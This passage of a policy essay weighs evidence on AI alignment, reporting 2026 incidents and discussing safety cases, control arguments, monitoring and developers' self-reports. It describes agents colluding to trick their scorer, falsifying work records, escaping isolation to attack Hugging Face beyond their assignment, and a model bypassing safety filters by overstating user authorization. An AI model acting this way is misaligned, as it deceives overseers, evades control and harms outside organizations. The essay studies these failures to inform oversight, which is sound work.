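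These results make it unlikely that innocent mistakes explain all of the attacks. They do not show that Mythos 5 intended to hurt anyone, and a model that gives a bad excuse may not be hiding a plan. But the behavior is unsafe even without a hidden plan, just as a bookkeeper would be unsafe to employ if he forged an invoice after deciding, for no good reason, that the company was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

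Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at noticing tests. A legislator could not tell which from the falling attack rate alone. Comparing runs in which the models showed no sign of suspicion would help, but only if researchers could detect suspicion the models did not express.

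### Abilities that earlier tests missed

An accurate test result can go out of date. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and it acknowledged that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI's earlier work also shows how easily testers can underestimate a model. Standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent may use, and when AISI raised the caps, its measurements of agents' abilities changed. A model that fails to do something harmful in a test may therefore be able to do it with more computing power than the test allowed.

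The attack on Hugging Face began with a similar underestimate. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability in which each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they began working together to trick the program that would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal answers.

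OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then began rewriting its safety document, most of which dated from December 2023. The company had decided which safeguards a model needed partly by judging its abilities, so one wrong judgment weakened two kinds of protection.

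As in Vaid's experiments, testing the agents one at a time would probably not have revealed the danger. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own success to run experiments that gave the group information. Trials are also not independent if one agent can influence the next, so 1,200 agents that share advice provide much less evidence than 1,200 that don't. AISI had the same problem on a smaller scale when one of its agents left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it had left.

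The incident also weakened confidence in the evidence. Agents researched ways to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read those records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. None was large, but auditors can no longer assume that a transcript describes what an agent did. Because there were over a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they thought were often unreliable.

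Some experts denied that the incident showed misalignment. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, who said the model "was doing what it was asked". On this view, the instructions were at fault. OpenAI had indeed asked the agents to hack something, and it had given many of them tasks nobody could complete. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assignment. That makes them misaligned with OpenAI's intentions, even if better instructions might have prevented the attack.

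One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a "major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. AISI had meanwhile reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so attempts to trick the scorer were not limited to OpenAI's experiment.

### Rare failures with very large consequences

A failure rate doesn't measure how much damage each failure does or whether failures happen together. Three thousand agents attacking one hospital network at once could do far more harm than three thousand failing separately. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that met the same obstacle did respond together.

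The most serious failures may also be too rare for random testing to find. Suppose a model would try to escape its developer's control once in ten billion uses. At a billion uses a day, it would try about once every ten days. Testers would need 30 billion trials without an escape attempt to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

Testers can find a failure in far fewer trials if they know what triggers it. Suppose one task in 10,000 is impossible and an agent cheats on a tenth of those. Random tests would catch it once in 100,000 trials on average, but tests using only impossible tasks would catch it about once in ten. Both AISI's incident and OpenAI's suggest that impossible tasks are worth testing this way. If an agent passed, that would rule out one route to disaster fairly convincingly, but the tests wouldn't cover triggers nobody had thought of.

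Some triggers are also too dangerous to use in a test, such as a real opportunity to take over a country's power grid. Testers can safely simulate the grid to see whether the model declines to take it over, but the more extreme the opportunity, the more easily the model may guess that it isn't real. Tests are therefore likely to be least informative about the failures that a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent.

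### Whether confidence carries over to the next model

Policymakers mostly need to know about models that don't exist yet. Hubinger thinks evidence from current models is of limited help, because the misaligned ones have been easy to catch. They have written their bad intentions into their reasoning, and researchers have brought out the misbehavior with invented scenarios. He doubts that misaligned models will stay this easy to catch.

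He starts from the idea that a language model can play many characters, and that reinforcement learning favors the ones that succeed. A weak model would imitate a superintelligence badly, so training favors less ambitious characters drawn from fiction about AI. Training a more capable model may instead favor characters based on the model's own prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave. A misaligned character of this kind could be much better at concealment than one that resorted to blackmail like a fictional villain.

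A commenter on the same post replied that pretraining gives models a benign starting point and that reinforcement learning selects only slightly for the dangerous traits, so developers will never use enough reinforcement learning to produce them. That may be right, but it is a prediction about training on a scale nobody has tried.

The results from 2026 do not show alignment improving steadily with each release. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain (code that other programs rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its alignment tests.

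The shelved model is also the most encouraging of the year's three cases. OpenAI found a problem in testing before release and acted on it, at some commercial cost. This is good evidence that the tests can detect at least some kinds of misalignment in a new model. Estimating how many kinds they miss would require planting flaws in models or thoroughly searching later use for problems.

Counting aligned generations of models will not give strong confidence that the next one will be aligned. If five generations in a row were aligned, and each had the same independent chance of failing, the failure rate per generation could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Ten aligned generations would lower that bound to 26%, and 59 would lower it to 5%. This calculation also assumes that successive models resemble each other, which is least plausible when capability is rising fast. AISI has found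 that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete alone doubles every few months.

Correct predictions would be much stronger evidence. Before training each model, a developer could publish predictions of, for example, how often it would cheat on impossible tasks or how it would behave in a team, and outsiders could check them afterward. If such predictions held for four or five generations of models, including a large jump in capability and a major change in training, the developer would probably understand why its models behaved well. The choice of four or five is a judgment. The case would be stronger still if failures also became less common in trials that models did not identify as possible tests, auditors kept finding deliberately planted flaws as models became more capable, and searches of real use found no kinds of failure that the tests had missed.

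Nobody was close by this standard in 2026, because AISI and OpenAI were surprised by how their agents behaved. Hubinger thinks that once people can no longer judge a model directly, the best evidence for a training method will probably come from testing it on model organisms beforehand. He also hopes such experiments will persuade others that the hard problems are real. One commenter pointed out that a good experiment should be just as able to show that they are not.

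Optimists reply that people don't need this much confidence before they proceed. Garriga-Alonso wrote in the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that when a bridge falls, engineers apply what they learn to the next one, and that AI developers can do the same. The events of 2026 partly support him. AISI tightened its control of internet access and began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and OpenAI extended its monitoring. None of the three cases caused a catastrophe, and developers or testers learned something from each.

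But this kind of learning depends on people noticing failures soon enough. Anthropic's January incident went undetected for about seven months, and an AI company can train and release several models in that time. If developers keep retraining a model until it passes the tests, they also can't tell from the score whether they have removed the fault or only its visible signs.

The larger disagreement is about whether lessons from mistakes that people survive apply to mistakes they would not survive. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argued that the two situations might be similar in the ways that matter, much as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The comparison is fair, but it supports a narrower conclusion than optimists need. Australian sockets supply about twice the voltage of American ones, so plenty of American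 appliances would burn out there. Manufacturers can predict which ones without testing every appliance in Australia, because they understand electricity. AI developers have no comparable theory of what changes when a model becomes able to overpower the people supervising it.

The optimists' argument is therefore strongest for models whose worst failures would be small and visible. Developers can keep more failures small and visible by releasing a model in stages and watching it closely at each stage. The Institute for Security and Technology favors this approach, with authorization renewed along the way, over relying mainly on tests before release. Staged release would offer the least protection against a model capable enough to behave well at every stage until people could no longer stop it.

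## Safety cases as evidence for a technical solution

A regulator with test results still has to decide whether they show that a model is safe enough to approve. In several other industries, the company seeking approval must supply the reasoning in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition, under which the document must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

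### How a safety case is built

Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new frontier model as a coding agent on the company's internal systems. The safety case would begin with the top claim that, over the next six months, the agent will not seriously damage an outside organization's systems, leak the model, or get a harmful flaw into software that customers use. Nobody can check this directly, so the developer divides it into narrower claims.

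| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could do serious harm only in these ways | Reviews by security experts; past incidents | The agent's tools and permissions stay the same | The agent gets new tools, or causes an unexpected kind of harm |
| The agent cannot get out of its isolated environment | Repeated attempts to break out | The testers are at least as good at hacking as the agent | Someone finds a new security hole |
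| If it gets out, staff will stop it before it does serious damage | Timed drills | Staff can tell what the agent is doing | Staff respond too slowly to a real alert |
| Reviewers will catch harmful flaws in its code | Tests with flaws planted on purpose | The agent's flaws would be no subtler than the planted ones | Reviewers start approving code without reading it |

A developer needs an argument to show that evidence establishes a sub-claim. Testers' failure to break out in 200 attempts is reassuring only if they were as good at hacking as the agent, and the developer has to explain why it thinks they were. Feakins and colleagues found that one published template omits this step and goes straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

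*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) acknowledges that some doubt will remain even in a good case. Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each sub-claim in the table, and the doubts are independent. The argument requires a complete list of harms and good code review, but only one of the other two sub-claims has to hold, since staff can stop an agent that gets out. The developer's confidence in the whole argument is then 0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.05²), or about 90%. If anything that let the agent out would also stop staff from catching it, the second safeguard adds nothing and confidence falls to 0.95³, or about 86%.

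Shared weaknesses of this kind do occur. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's agents in the attack on Hugging Face used one internal service, meant for fetching software packages, both to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. A safety case that treated the barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet as independent would have greatly overstated their combined strength.

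### What other industries learned

Britain formally introduced safety cases in nuclear regulation in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Military aviation took up the practice, and from 1994 British railway operators needed an accepted safety case to run trains. The regulator sets a goal, and the company argues that its design meets it. This approach is attractive for AI because nobody yet knows enough to write a reliable list of required design features.

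A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise and missed the danger. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a new model because its earlier models had caused no disaster.

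Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has criticized AI safety cases on similar grounds. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern is reasonable, since a team that has to argue for safety may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, and that engineers should start it when they begin designing the system and revise it until they retire the system.

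But they think most work on AI safety cases fails to do this. It concludes that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers test for problems such as bird strikes, but they argue for safety mainly by pointing to design decisions they made to prevent accidents. An AI developer could likewise explain how it changed the training data to keep a model from learning about bioweapons, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read.

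### Inability, control and trustworthiness

The coding agent's safety case relies on safeguards (control). A developer could instead argue that the agent is not capable of serious harm (inability), or that it is capable but would not try (trustworthiness). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses these three categories, which come from an earlier framework in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). That framework also included a fourth argument, meant for much more powerful systems, that people could defer to the judgment of credible AI advisers.

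| Argument | Main evidence | Why it gets harder as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model could not do serious harm even if it tried | Tests of dangerous abilities, in which testers help the model do its best | The model may gain the ability |
| Control: safeguards would stop the model if it tried | Determined attempts to defeat the safeguards | The model may become better at defeating them than the testers |
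| Trustworthiness: the model would not try | Its training and behavior, ideally with an explanation of how one produced the other | The model may become better at seeming trustworthy |

Inability is the easiest argument to accept because it holds however badly aligned the model is. A model that cannot write a working computer virus will not release one. The developer mainly has to show that testers did not underestimate the model's abilities, which means testing it with good tools and plenty of computing power.

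An inability argument may not carry over to new models, because developers are trying to make them more capable. Suppose the best model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 8 hours, a serious attack on a power company would take an expert 64 hours, and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. After three doublings, or one year, new models could complete 64-hour tasks. The developer could not use the inability argument for those models, even if it remained sound for today's.

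By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rely on such an argument for hacking. It announced preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for that evidence in smaller runs.

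A control argument can still hold when a model is capable of causing harm. *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, which researchers at AISI and elsewhere published in 2025, considers a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and must not leak sensitive information. The developer would have to show that its testers had brought out the agent's full ability to leak information, that the safeguards would work at least as well in real use as in testing, and that its predictions of real leaks from the test results were cautious. The argument doesn't require the agent to have good intentions. But once the model is a better hacker than the testers, it becomes harder to show that they have found the best way around a safeguard.

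Control arguments also rely on people being able to tell what a model is doing, often by reading its written reasoning. In an October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that this is getting harder with the most advanced models. All three had worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them, and Korbak was also the lead author of the control sketch. They wrote that the industry does not yet know how to develop models safely if it cannot monitor them. If they are right, changing how a model reasons could invalidate a company's control argument, even if the new model is no better at hacking.

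Only a trustworthiness argument requires the model to be aligned. AISI researchers set one out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). Their argument concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue and a judge rewards the more convincing one. The hope is that lying will lose, because an equally capable opponent can point out the lie.

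To make the argument, the developer has to show that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The link between debate and honesty is the hardest to show. A dishonest debater might build an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. The judge may then reward the dishonest debater, and training would teach the agent to obscure flaws in its arguments rather than tell the truth.

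The last part shows that even a trustworthiness argument depends on where a developer uses the model. A research team that repeats important experiments can tolerate an agent that occasionally reports a false result, but the same small rate of dishonesty might be unacceptable if the agent controlled a chemical plant.

A strong trustworthiness argument would probably need evidence of why the model behaves well, since good behavior alone can have several explanations. Such evidence is still scarce. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the evidence in published work on AI safety and lists far more works that use behavioral testing than works that explain behavior by internal mechanisms.

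### What OpenAI requires before and during training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that apply safety cases to reinforcement learning runs on frontier models. The company would therefore have to justify a model's safety before finishing it. This partly answers the objection Feakins and colleagues made in March, though pretraining comes before reinforcement learning.

According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The alignment part includes finding and repairing training tasks that would reward cheating, and tracking whether the model changes its behavior when it notices a test. For containment, the company must keep tamper-proof records of the agents' work. Monitoring must be able to catch known kinds of misalignment, and staff must respond to priority alerts by a deadline.

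Another employee then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. Next, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, for review. Any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

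Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company must also activate a plan to pause every affected run if it discovers something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. These are lapse conditions like those in the table for the coding agent, and they are the best part of the guidelines. If staff are absent or overwhelmed, the run stops without anyone having to persuade others to stop it.

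The written dissent could help prevent another Nimrod, because it makes it somebody's job to argue that the system is not safe. Clymer and colleagues had similarly suggested that reviewers read a "risk case" against a system alongside the safety case for it. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a safety case would be better without a critic.

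A more serious weakness is that the training team must answer the dissent but need not accept it. The named reviewers all work for OpenAI, and at least two lead the research that a veto would delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns with executives months before the company's models attacked outside organizations. Executives told them testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. Under the new guidelines, a similar warning in a dissent would at least require a written answer, and a single reviewer who took it seriously could stop the run.

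Employees would also have to feel safe writing a dissent. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissals have made people still at OpenAI afraid to speak. They deny wrongdoing, and their letter does not allege that OpenAI punished them for objecting to a safety case. But one of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's safety cases program, so employees who write dissents may well have noticed. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the same time and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

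OpenAI aspires to safety cases as rigorous as those of older industries but says it can't yet produce them because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can build a safety argument from parts whose behavior is well understood, but a language model has no comparable parts, so its developer must argue mostly from tests of the whole model. In September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice.

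OpenAI's November 18 update divides a model's life into research, use by company staff, and public release. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI relies on different arguments at each stage. During research it depends mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff then use the model outside isolation, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, OpenAI relies more on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring. After public release it adds investigations of suspicious use. The argument from alignment therefore becomes more important as more people are exposed to the model. That makes sense only if the evidence of alignment also becomes stronger, and OpenAI does require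 further alignment tests before the model moves to each new stage.

The update also closes a gap in the September guidelines. On September 20, an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but that staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. Pausing the job for unanswered alerts would not have helped, because a person had already responded. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In safety-case terms, an assumption about containment had failed, and the company changed the safeguards that depended on it.

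### What a sound safety case would justify

A regulator who accepted the coding agent's entire safety case would have good reason to let the developer use that agent on those systems for six months. The developer would have to revise the case and show that the argument still held before selling the agent to hospitals, retraining it or giving it new permissions.

The regulator would have learned almost nothing about whether the agent was aligned, because the argument would work equally well for an agent with bad intentions. A hundred sound cases of this kind would show that developers were good at building safeguards, but all hundred models might be misaligned. Sound inability cases would show only that the models were too weak to do serious harm.

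A sound trustworthiness case would be evidence that a particular model is aligned. It would support the broader claim that researchers have a technical solution only if parts of the argument also applied to other models. In the debate sketch, for example, someone might prove that any system good enough at debate is mostly honest. Developers could reuse that result for every model they trained through debate, but they would still need new evidence about each model's skill at debate, its behavior over time and the setting in which it is used.

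This suggests judging progress by whether a developer can reuse more of its safety argument with each new model, and whether the reused parts keep predicting how new models behave. If both are true, the developer is getting closer to a technical solution for that range of models. If it has to rebuild the whole argument each time, it may have a series of safe products but no method that it knows will work on the next one.

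Safety cases fit most naturally with licensing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using them to judge whether companies comply with any future regulation. Clymer and colleagues proposed turning successful arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues oppose this because a safety case should address a particular system's risks and change as people learn more. Regulators could reasonably set some rules for all developers, such as which harms count as serious and which events cancel an approval, and let each developer choose its own argument.

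If anyone may download a model, its developer could not limit the safety case to one deployment setting or make a control argument. The developer would have to show that the model is incapable of causing serious harm, or can be trusted not to, and that this would remain true after further training.

A developer of superintelligence could not argue that the system is unable to do harm, since it would by definition be better than people at the skills needed. Control would require safeguards that hold against something more capable than the people who designed and tested them. The safety case would therefore have to rest mostly on the system's trustworthiness, where the evidence is weakest. A sound safety case for a 2026 coding agent would give someone less reason to oppose that agent, but they could still support a ban on superintelligence.

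## How much weight to give a developer's own claims

Most of the evidence in a developer's safety case comes from the developer's own tests. If nobody independent has been able to check that evidence, the safety case's conclusion is an unverified claim. The claim may well be true, but a policymaker often has to decide how much weight to give it before anyone can find out.

### How far an announcement should move a reader

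The weight a developer's claim deserves depends on how much more likely the developer would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. If a company would make the same announcement about any model, the announcement provides no information about the model it describes.

Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model meets some alignment standard. The developer would announce success 90% of the time if the model met the standard, and 50% of the time if it didn't. Out of 100 models like this one, the policymaker would expect 20 to meet the standard.

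| Stage | Models that meet the standard | Models that don't | Chance that the model meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The developer announces success | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| The model also passes an independent check | 16.2 | 4 | 80% |

The independent check in the last row passes 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the model meets the standard by 9 (90 divided by 10), while the announcement multiplied them by only 1.8 (90 divided by 50). Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio.

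Even a completely honest company's claims can be weak evidence, because a developer that sincerely trusts a faulty test will also announce success. The 50% therefore does not mean that the developer would lie half the time. If the developer in the example announced nothing, the chance would fall to about 5% (2 models out of 42), which is a bigger change in the odds than the announcement caused. Repeating the announcement would add almost no evidence, since a company that has made a claim once will probably make it again whether or not it is true.

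The rise to 80% also depends on the check being able to catch mistakes the developer missed. A reviewer who only reread the developer's test results would miss many of the same mistakes, so the figure should rise much less.

### Which results a developer publishes

A developer that runs many tests can publish only the ones that went well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. The site let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several nearly identical models gave an advantage.

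What happened on Chatbot Arena, which measures popularity, can also happen with safety tests. Suppose a sound model passes any given test 90% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. If the developer named one test in advance and the model passed it, a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was sound should raise that to 53%. But if the developer ran ten independent tests and mentioned only one that the model passed, the reader should raise it only to about 22%, because an unsound model would have an 89% chance of passing at least one. Readers therefore need to know how many tests the developer ran to interpret a good result.

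Developers can also be selective in what they disclose about changes to their own standards. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how the companies promise to test for and respond to severe risks. Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision told readers what had changed. For 64% of the significant changes, the account did not make clear which commitment had changed and in what direction. This was true of 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For 30% of the significant changes, the account did not even mention the general kind of commitment involved. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment.

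An AI system did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern also may not be deliberate, because whoever summarizes a revision may not know about every edit. Still, a company's statement that a model "meets our safety standard" deserves less weight if the company may have lowered the standard without saying so. The simplest remedy is to publish a marked-up copy showing every edit, as Anthropic has done for several versions of its main framework. For a separate compliance document, Anthropic published a list of changes but withdrew the three earlier texts, so nobody can check the list against them.

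### Which measures a developer chooses

A developer can publish every result honestly and still mislead people if the tests measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking.

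| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 33% |
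| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, students' scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%. A company could therefore have improved its scores on several "safety" benchmarks just by training a larger model, while that model became more inclined to flatter its users.

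The bookkeeper's agent could answer every question in the ETHICS benchmark correctly and still invent ledger entries, because the benchmark tests whether a model can recognize wrongdoing, not whether it will avoid it. Higher scores on such benchmarks don't show that alignment is keeping pace with capability, though they can be good for users, who benefit when a model repeats fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

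Those models are now old, and later work suggests that the problem has partly changed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. These models' general knowledge had almost no correlation with their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, though in a larger group of models the correlation was a modest 0.34. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on which company made them. At least some current tests therefore measure more than capability.

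But the benchmarks disagreed about which models were safest. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did best on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but second to last at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may do well partly because it is incompetent. On another benchmark, R-Judge, a program that labeled every record of an agent's behavior "unsafe" without reading it would have scored 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested.

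These benchmarks measure different things, so their results need not agree. The danger is that a developer can truthfully advertise whichever one favors its model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks that Wang and colleagues cite, found recurring gaps between the behavior that benchmarks measure and the risks people cite them for.

More documentation alone would not solve this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting test results, warns that developers may treat a complete report as proof of a rigorous test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that disclosure rules focus on safety outcomes rather than long lists of metrics.

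### What drug trials show about commercial stakes

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong financial incentive to conclude that it is safe to sell. The best measurements of how much such incentives affect research come from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

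An effect of that size can weaken the evidence from a favorable result more than it seems to. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favorable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of all results are then favorable, and a favorable result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Sponsorship would raise the share of favorable results from 50% to about 64%. If all the extra favorable results came from drugs that don't work, 47% of those drugs would get one, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.7.

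Some of the difference between sponsored studies and others may be innocent, because companies may prefer to test the drugs they have most reason to believe in. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which is harder to excuse.

The standard checks for poor methods did not explain the bias. Sponsored trials did as well as others on most of them and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) explains how this can happen. Besides paying for a trial, companies or their contractors usually design it, analyze the data and draft the article, so they can compare their drug with a poorly chosen alternative, pick a convenient measure of success, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

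More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Only 5 of the 409 trials made their data available.

AI developers have even more control over their safety tests than drug companies have over their trials. They build the model, usually design the tests, and decide what to publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some of Anthropic's main results depend on internal tools and methods that outsiders cannot use, and that this is common across the industry. Drug regulators receive failed trials as well as successful ones, and researchers used those records to discover that medical journals had made antidepressants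 look more effective than they were. An AI company may have no comparable duty to submit its failed tests.

On the other hand, AI researchers would be among the victims of a catastrophe, whereas drug company staff need not take the drug. Millions of users would also soon notice a false claim about everyday behavior. The comparison with medicine is still a good reason to expect developers' results to lean in their favor, even when the methods look sound. But it gives no reliable estimate of how far, because the leading models have had too few independent tests to compare with the developers' results.

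### Signs of a credible claim

A claim deserves more weight if the developer has done something that it would probably have avoided had the claim been false.

One sign that a developer's claim is credible is that it goes against the developer's interest. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also said that it likely posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Both can be true, since a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. The second statement is more credible because it was bad for business. Anthropic later disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

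A developer can also win trust by admitting something that does it little harm. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, so admitting them probably did the company little harm. Anthropic also reported finding no overtly malicious actions, but this is an ordinary favorable claim, and the admission is not much reason to give it more weight.

A developer's prediction deserves more weight when it is made in advance, because events can prove it wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe such a test at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an older model, replaced the last reply in each with one written by the new model, and counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 faults. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved with real users.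 OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across these and some retrospective forecasts.

Williams and colleagues also reported what went wrong. They had expected their method to beat the simple guess that each fault would remain as common as it was in the previous model, but overall it didn't. They also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Reporting these failures makes their successful forecasts more believable. But OpenAI also measured the outcomes itself, using private conversations, and the method could not be expected to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

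Releasing data or models lets others repeat the work. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated OpenAI's method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with older models. Its forecasts were usually within about a factor of three of the rates in real use, so outsiders could use the same data to check a developer's claims about ordinary chat. They could learn much less about agents, because errors were about 37 times larger for the faults most closely tied to agents' work.

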